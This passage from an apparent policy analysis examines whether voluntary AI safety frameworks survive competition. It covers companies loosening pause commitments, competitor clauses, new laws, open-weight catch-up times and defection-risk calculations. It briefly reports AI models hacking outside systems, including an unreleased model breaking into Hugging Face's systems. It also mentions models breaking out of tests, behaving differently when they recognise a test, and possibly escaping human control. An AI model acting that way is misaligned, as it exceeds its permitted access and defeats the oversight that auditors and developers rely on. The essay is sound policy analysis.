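A high score did not guarantee that a company would avoid safety problems later. OpenAI had the best score at the end of 2024. According to Basu, *The New York Times* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The other two companies with testing accidents, Anthropic and Meta, had also scored well. This does not mean that high scorers are more careless, because the scores were nearly two years old by then, the most capable models are the most likely to break out of a test,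 and a company that hides its accidents looks safer than one that reports them.

The Accord's auditors should be able to see much that outside scorers can't, including security arrangements and unpublished test results, but they will report to the board of the company that hired them. If the reports stay there, a future scorecard can record only that the company has an auditor. That may reveal little about the company's conduct, since outside certification under Responsible Care had no discernible average effect on members' emissions.

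AI auditors also face a difficulty that chemical inspectors did not, because a model may be able to recognise a test and behave differently during it. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) argues that disclosure stops working as a remedy once a model can do this. Rost's ratings of six forms of AI oversight are one person's judgements, and they can't separate the effect of more capable models from that of weaker institutions. But the difficulty applies to any score that relies on testing, so an auditor who had read every document a company has could still rate its model as safer than it is.

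## Changes in AI companies' own safety policies

The study of the White House promises scored companies at a single date, so it can't show whether any became less careful over time. Companies' safety frameworks are better evidence because several companies have published successive dated versions. More companies have published frameworks since 2023, but some of the first to do so have loosened their rules.

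### What a safety framework contains

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed the idea of a safety framework, and Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

Most frameworks are sets of if-then rules. The company picks a dangerous capability, such as being able to help someone with a basic science education make a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model has that capability, the company has to add safeguards, usually including filters that block dangerous answers and tighter security to stop anyone from stealing the model's weights. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for models with "High" capability, and during development as well for models with "Critical" capability.

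Many frameworks also cover what happens if the safeguards aren't ready in time. METR found conditions for halting a release in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight. Six companies had both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. A halt is probably the most commercially damaging step a framework can require, since a company that stops training may fall behind its rivals.

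All twelve companies allowed for later changes to their frameworks. A company can therefore always follow its framework and still end up with much weaker rules than it started with.

### Competitor clauses

At least six companies took rivals' models into account when judging how much risk their own models added, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British non-profit.

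| Company | Date of the wording | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2024 | Lower safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Make some safeguards depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
| Meta | February 2025 | Treat a model as critical only if a disaster could not happen without that particular model |
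| Microsoft | February 2025 | Consider how much a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Consider how much a model adds to public research and existing tools |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Adjust safeguards if another developer has a High or Critical model without comparable ones |

Anthropic and OpenAI had the clearest clauses on loosening their own restrictions, and both attached conditions. Anthropic's 2023 policy let it loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being on track to cause imminent global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. The 2024 version replaced the emergency requirement with promises to acknowledge the overall danger from AI systems, including Anthropic's own, and to press the US government to act.

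OpenAI said it would lower its safeguards only after rigorously confirming that a rival had such a model without comparable safeguards, and concluding that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would announce the change, keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's, and share information to show this. Staying stricter than the rival would stop companies from repeatedly undercutting one another, but the others could still settle just above the level of the laxest company.

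A single lax rival can be enough to trigger either clause, which corresponds to a tolerance of 1 in the cascade model. If every company has a tolerance of 1, the rule collapses as soon as any of them relaxes, so each additional capable developer is one more company that could start the collapse.

No company appears to have openly used such a clause. When OpenAI released its first model rated Critical in September 2026, it argued that its own safeguards were good enough, without appealing to a rival's weaker ones. But the Meta, Microsoft and Amazon wording could take effect without an announcement, since a company could give its model a lower risk rating because similar models were already available.

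### Why matching a laxer rival can add risk

If a criminal can already get help from a rival's model, a company that blocks the same request may do little to prevent the crime. It still has to pay for the safeguards, which also block some legitimate customers. Anthropic's old policy described the extra risk from lowering its own safeguards in that situation as "small".

Williams and colleagues reply that companies seldom know enough to rely on this argument. A company would have to establish that its rival's model was as capable as its own, but companies have trouble measuring the capabilities of even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards without having determined whether the model needed them. A company would also have to show that its rival's safeguards were weaker, but rivals keep some of their safeguards secret. Commercial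 pressure tempts companies to choose the cheaper option when they are unsure.

Even with perfect information, the argument works only if criminals know about the unsafe model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both models together. Suppose 30% of would-be attackers know about an obscure model without safeguards, while 90% know about a famous one that refuses to help them. If the famous model's developer drops its safeguards, the share of attackers who can get help rises from 30% to at least 90%.

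The argument is weaker still for accidents, because their harm adds up across users. A second chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice endangers its own users, no matter how bad the first one is. Each model that might escape human control also adds risk, and escaped models might help each other.

Total risk could rise suddenly if one company lowers its safeguards and several others follow to avoid losing business. It could also rise in steps that each look harmless. If six companies, one after another, each accept a 5% increase in total risk, the total ends up 34% higher. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, has warned of this "risk creep".

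Courts might not accept the argument either. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who breathes asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the disease. Each mine's operator could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, but some courts would hold all five liable. An AI company that had guarded against a danger and then stopped would also find it hard to argue that the resulting harm was unforeseeable.

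### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Anthropic's original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. Later versions kept the commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed that commitment on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table below draws partly on Williams and Freund's comparison in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

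| Subject | Old policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or release of dangerous models without adequate safeguards | A promise to delay only in two competitive situations |
| Current safeguards against chemical and biological misuse | Anthropic must have them | Anthropic must keep them |
| Security against theft by governments | Anthropic's own commitment for more capable models | A recommendation for the whole industry |
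| Response to rivals | Strict by default, but looser if a rival is lax | Less strict by default, but stricter if rivals are strict or Anthropic has a clear lead |
| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | A report on overall risk every three to six months, plus a list of safety goals |

Both of Anthropic's promises to delay cover "highly capable" models, which it defined as models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can already make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if Anthropic has several close rivals and one of them cannot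 make that argument. Each additional capable developer makes both promises less likely to take effect.

Anthropic has since revised the definition of the threshold. In November 2026 it disclosed in an amended S-1 securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Whether it has promised to delay now depends partly on its position relative to its rivals.

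In April, Anthropic also clarified that it could pause voluntarily in other circumstances, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. This signals an intention, but outsiders couldn't use it to show that Anthropic had broken a promise.

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was that one company can't keep the risk low if others carry on. It argued that if careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen. The announcement, Anthropic (2026), gave further reasons:

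- Tests often couldn't settle whether a model had reached a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act.
- Politicians had become more interested in competitiveness and growth than in safety.
- The strongest security measures might be impossible for one company to achieve without help from governments.

In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition".

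Williams and Freund at first disliked the change to Anthropic's safety policy but became more positive about it. They thought the company had been unlikely to pause anyway, and that admitting this was better than retaining a promise it wouldn't keep. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it could have forced a pause. They valued the new risk reports, which also cover some models that the company uses only internally. But Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work, and Williams and Freund worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the extra reporting.

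According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and some now consider AI companies' safety promises worthless.

A weakness of Anthropic's argument about falling behind is that any developer can make it. If every company believes it is more responsible than its rivals, each can conclude that the world is safer if it keeps going, and none will pause. The argument could still be true of one of them, but outsiders would need evidence from the companies' conduct to know which.

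### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Under its first framework, from 2023, OpenAI could not release any model with more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that after the April 2025 revision, the company could release a high-risk model with suitable safeguards, and would consider releasing a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar. The first change is smaller than it sounds, because the 2023 limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, while the new levels describe what the model can do. The second did loosen the policy, although the competitor clause came with the conditions described above.

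Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, did not mention competitors' models. The February 2025 version made the company's adoption of safeguards depend partly on other companies. Google DeepMind deleted the sentence that said so in September 2025, but kept the argument that some safeguards do society little good unless all the relevant developers use them. The company can also still lower its security for a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker security.

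In February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing any model that reached its critical threshold if the company could not reduce the danger. But a model reaches that threshold only if a disaster could not happen without it. Read literally, this means that if two companies have equally dangerous models, neither model counts as critical, because an attacker could use the other one. As the number of capable developers grows, any single model becomes less likely to meet Meta's definition. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

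### The July 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, publishes a regular index of AI companies' safety practices. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that Anthropic came first with a C+ and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI failed.

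The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. They called this "moving the goalposts". METR had found conditions for halting both development and release in six companies' frameworks, including those of these four. The index is evidence that established companies loosened their own rules, and the arrival of newcomers with lower standards can't explain that change.

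The institute has long called for aggressive action against AI risk, and several of its reviewers share its concerns, so opinions about how much safety is enough could easily affect a grade. Those opinions matter less for the finding on pausing, because readers can check it against the published policies, and Anthropic itself explained its change.

The failing grades are harder to interpret because the reviewers relied mainly on public documents and a survey that xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer, so a low grade may partly reflect secrecy. Mistral objected that the method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add the safety controls they need. It also told Axios that a handful of companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk, and that open models are a check on that power. This is a serious argument for having more producers, but it doesn't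 address misuse, since customers can also choose not to add safety controls.

### Companies that held back

The clearest evidence against a simple decline comes from OpenAI. In the summer of 2026, one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking capabilities in a different model, Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it would slow Astra's development, as its framework required, until it had the right safeguards.

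OpenAI stopped one type of training on its latest models for two weeks and paused its largest planned training run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes great cost and delays to the company's research. The new monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The company restarted the large run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and released Astra on 3 September with limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

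The delay was short, and OpenAI decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough. Even so, a leading company slowed down while its rivals kept working, and the framework seems to have been one reason. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI plans to rewrite the framework now that models are reaching its highest thresholds. The new version could tighten the rules or drop them as too burdensome.

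Moonshot, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, accepted a more permanent loss. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement it could have had.

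Removing material from training suits an open-weight model better than a filter does, because users can switch off a filter but can't easily restore knowledge the model never had. A skilled user could still train the missing material back in, and a model that scores 81% still has plenty of ability to misuse. Even with this restraint, the model led the open-weight models on one independent index by early December, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Moonshot is only one company, but its choice is evidence against assuming that later or more open developers will always be careless.

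### Laws built on company practice

The law now requires some of what companies once did voluntarily. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, including the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities. New York's RAISE Act also requires frameworks. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable models, and its Code of Practice sets out one way to meet those duties. Companies that sign the code must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached.

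Anthropic says that its policy and similar ones helped inform these laws. If so, voluntary rules can have a lasting effect even when the companies that wrote them later retreat from them. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European requirements (OpenAI, 2026), and Anthropic has one too.

The laws mostly fix the procedure and leave companies to choose how strict to be. The Californian law requires a company to follow its own framework but lets it rewrite any threshold it finds inconvenient. This duty may even give companies a reason to promise less. In Europe, it remains unclear how far competitor clauses are allowed. Williams and colleagues think the code lets companies compare themselves with open models when deciding how well to protect their weights, but find it less clear whether companies can do so for other safeguards.

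### How far rivals explain the changes

Companies often cite their rivals, but the timing of their policies is weaker evidence of imitation than it seems. The six companies in the competitor table adopted their wording within about seven months, as they might if they were copying one another. However, the deadline set by the Paris summit explains much of this clustering. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks just before the deadline, so they had no earlier ones to relax.

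New evidence about the models better explains why Anthropic acted when it did. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it rewrote its safety policy, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently (Anthropic, 2026). A promise to pause constrains a company little while its models are far from the threshold. By early 2026, Anthropic could expect to face requirements that it doubted any company could meet alone.

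Competition from rivals helps explain why the company was unwilling to bear that burden, and government policy explains why it expected to bear it alone. A law that applied the same limits to every developer would have removed much of the fear of falling behind. Commercial pressure is harder to measure, because a company that sincerely fears a reckless rival could write the same clause as one that simply wants more sales. Williams and colleagues note that none of the frameworks openly lists competitive disadvantage as a reason, although safeguards can be slow and expensive.

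One way to tell these motives apart is to check whether a company supports rules that would also bind its rivals. Anthropic recommends that outside bodies judge the safety of all relevant frontier developers, but Williams and Freund think it does less to get stronger regulation than its own argument requires. Competition doesn't always prevent a company from slowing down, since a serious accident and an alarming test result led OpenAI to pause in a crowded market.

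None of this isolates the effect of the number of rivals, because Anthropic's reasoning would be much the same with a single reckless competitor close behind it. But as the number of capable developers grows, it becomes more likely that such a competitor exists and harder to show that none does.

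## Estimates of how many AI developers a voluntary standard can bear

No study has found a number of AI developers above which voluntary safety standards fail. An estimate has to combine measured quantities, such as what companies spend on computing, with unmeasured ones, such as the chance that a developer will abandon a safety rule next year. Even the number of capable producers is uncertain, because it depends on whether the danger comes only from the most advanced models or from any model above a fixed level of ability.

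### Two entry costs

Leading the field has become far more expensive. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, as the research organisation Epoch AI reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the cost of training leading models is growing by a factor of 3.5 each year.

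Matching a level of ability that another developer has already reached gets cheaper over time, because developers keep finding ways to do it with less computing. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Several estimates are near the low end, including three of about 3 to 4 listed in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. The highest comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by MIRI, an AI safety non-profit. It tracks the least computing any model had needed to reach each of several test scores, then averages the trends using subjective weights.

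Chips also deliver about 49% more performance per dollar each year. If a leading model costs $100 million to train today and these trends continue, a new leading model would cost about $1.2 billion in two years. By then, matching today's model would cost about $5 million if the computing needed falls threefold a year, or about $12,500 if it falls sixtyfold a year. The $12,500 figure is so low that it mainly shows the risk of extending the highest estimate for long.

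Small newcomers may gain less than these rates suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the improvement between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with the amount of computing a developer uses, so a company with a small budget would get only part of those benefits.

Even so, some followers have nearly matched leading models with much less computing. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, less than six months after OpenAI released GPT-5. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, Kimi K2.5 scores 148 and GPT-5 scores 150, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 11 times as much computing to train as Kimi K2.5, although it calls its GPT-5 figure speculative.

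A follower can also skip much of the research. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about a tenth of that went on the final training of models it released, and much of the rest on finding out what worked. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, reported spending $141 million and $216 million over later 12-month periods.

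Trailing developers can learn from published papers, rumours or a leading model's answers. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to learn from them. MiniMax put a larger share of its spending into final training than OpenAI did, as one would expect of a company that copies, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies.

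A person who downloads an open-weight model pays none of these costs. They only need to own or rent enough hardware to run it.

### How many developers there are

Few developers are at the frontier of AI. Epoch AI's estimates of computing power cover five leading developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips and SpaceXAI about 0.6 million. The newsletter Interconnects counted four substantial providers of closed models, but described the open-weight field as far more crowded.

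Forecasters usually count models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations as a sign that a model may pose "systemic risks". In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 public models at or above that level and another 22 that might be. The 33 came from 12 developers, including Aramco, ByteDance and Huawei. Many of the compute figures are estimates, because companies often don't disclose them.

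Two forecasts from 2025 extend such counts. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* covers notable models, meaning those that are highly cited, widely used or otherwise important. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* divides the total supply of AI computing among models of different sizes.

| What the forecast counts | Date | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models above 10²⁶ operations | Start of 2027 | about 30 | 10–80 |
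| Models above 10²⁵ operations | End of 2028 | – | 103–306 |
| Models above 10²⁶ operations | End of 2028 | – | 45–148 |
| Notable models above 10²⁶ operations | 2030 | 235 | 61–528 |
| Notable models with over a tenth of the largest model's training compute | 2030 | 11 | 3–56 |

On Epoch AI's central estimate, the number of models above a fixed level rises about eightfold in three years, but only 11 models would be close to the largest in 2030. If only models near the frontier are dangerous at any given time, a voluntary standard may need to cover only a few developers for years. If the danger begins at a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, the number of developers the standard must cover grows quickly.

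These forecasts count models, and one developer can make several. The mid-2025 list had 2.75 models for each developer. If that ratio held, 45 to 148 models would mean roughly 16 to 54 developers. Those numbers may be too high, because the ratio will probably rise as established developers add models. But a count based on computing misses developers that catch up using less of it. Kimi K2.5, for example, took fewer than 10²⁵ operations to train and isn't in any of these totals.

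### How long open-weight models take to catch up

Once a model can be downloaded, anyone with suitable hardware becomes a capable producer, so the number of developers matters less for the abilities that model has. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. For each open-weight release, it finds the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score on a combined index of tests.

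Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed models when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, only because time had passed. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind on its release. Several earlier leading releases had gaps between 64 and 175 days, including DeepSeek-R1 at 130.

Other tests give longer delays. Epoch AI puts the average at four months since January 2026, compared with three in its earlier estimate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete. The delay is longer for hacking, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

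*How far behind are open models?* finds that open models trail closed ones by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten on tests whose questions are private, possibly because developers can train for a test they have seen. That would make open models look better on public tests than they are in practice. All these figures count from the release of a closed model, but as Raschka notes, companies may have had private models with the same ability earlier.

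### The chance that nobody defects

If one careless developer is enough to cause a disaster, avoiding one depends on how likely it is that every developer keeps to the standard. Nobody has measured a developer's yearly chance of defecting, so every risk in the next two tables is an assumption. Of the developer counts in the tables, six is the number of companies that signed the White House Accord, nine is the number that the Future of Life Institute graded in July 2026, and twenty and fifty are close to the ends of the rough range for 2028.

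The first table assumes that developers decide independently.

| Developers | Highest yearly risk each can have if the overall risk is to stay under 5% | Overall risk if each has a 1% risk | Overall risk if each has a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.85% | 6% | 26% |
| 9 | 0.57% | 9% | 37% |
| 20 | 0.26% | 18% | 64% |
| 50 | 0.10% | 39% | 92% |

To keep the yearly chance of any defection at or below 5%, each developer could defect no more than about once in 117 years if there were six of them, or once in 390 years if there were 20. No company has a long enough record to show that it is so reliable. The 5% limit is also a choice, and someone worried about a catastrophe might want a much lower one.

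The history of safety frameworks gives a rough idea of how far companies are from that standard. Six companies had frameworks with conditions for halting both development and release, and by July 2026 they had had frameworks for a combined 12 years or so. The institute's reviewers judged that four of the six had weakened or dropped a commitment to pause, which is about one retreat for every three years that a company had a framework.

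Rewriting one's own promise is less serious than breaking a shared rule, and six companies are too few to estimate the rate reliably. Still, the estimated rate is about 40 times what a group of six could tolerate.

The calculation also assumes that every capable developer adopts the standard at the start, which hasn't been true of any AI pledge so far. Several capable developers haven't signed the Accord, so the chance that at least one is outside it is already 100%. This matters if the rules are meant to prevent a harm that any one of them could cause. The table shows how long an agreement might last once every capable developer has joined.

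### When developers face the same pressures

AI developers compete for the same customers and react to the same governments, so their decisions are unlikely to be independent. In the next table, each developer's average risk stays at about 1% a year, but the source of the risk varies.

In the shared case, developers can defect only in one year out of 20, when something like a price war gives each of them a 20% chance of defecting. The mixed case halves both kinds of risk, so each developer has an independent 0.5% chance of defecting every year, plus a 10% chance in the bad year.

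| Developers | Independent risks | Mixed | Shared risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.9% | 5.2% | 3.7% |
| 9 | 8.6% | 7.3% | 4.3% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 13.5% | 4.9% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 26.0% | 5.0% |

If all the risk is shared, even 50 developers stay at the 5% limit. The number of developers hardly matters compared with the frequency of bad years.

The most realistic column probably depends on who the developers are. Five American companies with similar investors would tend to face the same bad years. Adding Chinese, French and Emirati developers brings in other governments and sources of money, so more of the risk becomes independent. A group that grows by spreading to new countries could therefore weaken faster than one that grows within a single country.

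### What shortens a developer's horizon

An agreement also lasts only if each company gains more by keeping it than by breaking it. In the simple model of price competition, six companies can sustain an agreement only if each values profit next year at least 83% as much as the same profit this year. With 20 companies, the minimum is 95%.

A race makes such patience difficult. A developer that sees a one-in-five chance each year of a rival making its products worthless will value next year's profit at no more than 80% of this year's, even before interest. That is too low for six companies to sustain the standard. The one-in-five chance is an illustration, but the leading models do change often, and a company that must raise tens of billions of dollars for computing can't easily ask investors to wait for profits.

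A voluntary standard is harder to sustain when developers expect the race to end soon. If companies believe that whoever first builds an AI better than any human expert will dominate the market permanently, they may doubt that they will ever receive the profits that should reward restraint. Rivals would also have little time to punish a company that breaks the standard.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies a similar idea. In the model, companies divide their computing between research and other uses while AI improves from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Arriving early makes a company more likely to win a commercial prize, but going faster raises the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin them all. Each company counts only its own share of that loss, so it counts a third of the added danger when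 there are three companies and a twentieth when there are 20.

Three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, while a common limit on research would stretch it to 69 months. Each company races harder when there are more of them, provided the industry's total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on their number. If each company instead adds a fixed danger, companies may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. One company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule because its rivals only partly match the slowdown. The White House Accord doesn't slow the race in the model, since it requires audits but leaves each company free to choose its speed.

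The direction of Gan's result is more believable than its size, because the inputs are mostly assumptions. The 18 months and a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents both as illustrative. If the chance of catastrophe is below about 12%, the model can't reproduce the racing speed it starts from.

A limit on the share of computing that goes to research would also loosen as total computing grew. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a scenario in which a developer's total computing doubles every six months. A developer that halved its research share would be back to its original amount of research computing after six months. An agreement meant to last would need to become stricter over time.

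There are two good reasons not to treat 83% or 95% as a sharp cutoff. In a growing market, next year's profit is larger than this year's, which makes it more costly to lose. Companies can also talk to each other, and in Fonseca and Normann's experiment, groups of eight that talked kept prices well above what the theory allowed.

### Whether the 80% target from DNA carries over

IFP's target for DNA suppliers is more encouraging because a fifth of companies could skip screening, as long as attackers can't tell which ones and fear being reported. IFP adds that even having 75% of companies screen would reduce the risk substantially compared with 30%.

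Part of this reasoning applies to AI models that people use through a company's own service. The company can record a dangerous request, suspend the account and tell the police. But a user who is refused can open another account or try another chatbot within minutes, whereas a DNA buyer has to give a delivery address. The deterrent is therefore probably weaker for AI, though nobody has measured by how much.

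The reasoning fails for open-weight models. A developer that releases such a model wants everyone to know about it, and public rankings list the best ones by name. The developer also can't refuse or report the people who download the model.

Suppose 49 of 50 developers follow a strict standard and the other publishes a model without safeguards. The standard then covers 98% of developers, and perhaps a larger share of AI use, but anyone who wants the unprotected model's abilities can still get them.

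Developers can take precautions with open releases, as Moonshot did when it removed material on cyberattacks from its training data. The number of developers a standard covers also still matters for abilities that no open model has. A standard among the leading companies can protect those abilities until open models catch up, so the time that takes may be a better measure than the share of developers who comply.

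### Measuring the delay instead

On this view, the useful measure is how many months pass between when any model first has an ability and when anyone can run a model with that ability without restrictions. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that it might have critical hacking abilities. If an open-weight model matched it six and a half months after the release, which is Barry's current figure for the hacking gap, defenders would have a little over seven months from the announcement. This assumes that the gap for Astra matches the recent average and that developers trying to catch up learn little before the release.

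Adding developers shortens the delay, but each addition shortens it by less. Suppose each follower needs at least three months to match a new ability and is then equally likely to finish at any point in the following year. With five followers, the first finishes after five months on average. With 11 it takes four months, and with 23 it takes three and a half. These figures are illustrative, but they show why the measure suits a growing field. Doubling the number of followers shortens the preparation time by weeks but doesn't destroy the standard's value.

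The leading companies can also lengthen the delay. Denain and Wu's account suggests that followers save money partly by learning from leaders, so leaders could slow them by holding a model back, keeping methods private or blocking users who copy a model's answers in bulk. But keeping methods private also makes it harder for outside researchers to check whether a model is safe.

The value of a delay depends on what people can do with it. The table compares some defences with a gap of about six months.

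| Defence | Time it takes | Fits into six months? |
|---|---|---|
| A software maker fixes a reported flaw | Google's Project Zero normally allows 90 days | Yes, if users install the fix quickly |
| The 2026 US policy on screening DNA orders comes fully into force | About 11 months from publication | No |
| Vaccines reach enough people in poor countries | More than two years for COVID-19 | No |

The times come from past cases and current policy, but applying them to future defences is a guess. IFP expects vaccines and protective equipment to take years to develop and distribute even if AI speeds up the research. It still wants to slow attackers' access to dangerous abilities, because any extra time brings those defences closer to ready. A six-month delay therefore helps most against hacking and much less against biological weapons, where a delay would have to last for years or be combined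 with controls on materials.

Even for software, defenders may have less time than it seems. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported on its page *Open-weight models* that Z.ai's GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but had not yet sent them to users. In such cases, the relevant time for defenders is the days until people install an update, and the months it took an open model to catch up may already have passed.

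Critics of restricting open models add that delay also harms people. Mozilla, which supports open-source software, describes a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market, and East African farmers diagnosing crop disease on phones without a signal. Small organisations that can't afford the best closed models might also have to defend themselves with weaker ones. This objection is stronger against a delay on all models than against one limited to abilities such as building biological weapons.

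The delay can also shrink over time. *The Closing Window* warns that controls based on computing would probably stop working if one consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. If training such a model takes 10,000 chips today, a threefold yearly fall in the computing needed would reduce that to one chip in a little over eight years, and a sixtyfold yearly fall would do so in just over two. The starting figure is an assumption, and neither rate is certain to continue. The gap between open and closed models has not collapsed so far, and Epoch AI's latest average is slightly longer than its earlier one.

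For accidents at the frontier, the relevant group is the handful of leading companies. If one of them loses control of its newest model, the harm comes before any follower has caught up, so it doesn't matter how far behind the open-weight models are. The leading companies may stay few for years, but the record of their safety frameworks suggests that even six could be too many for voluntary promises alone.
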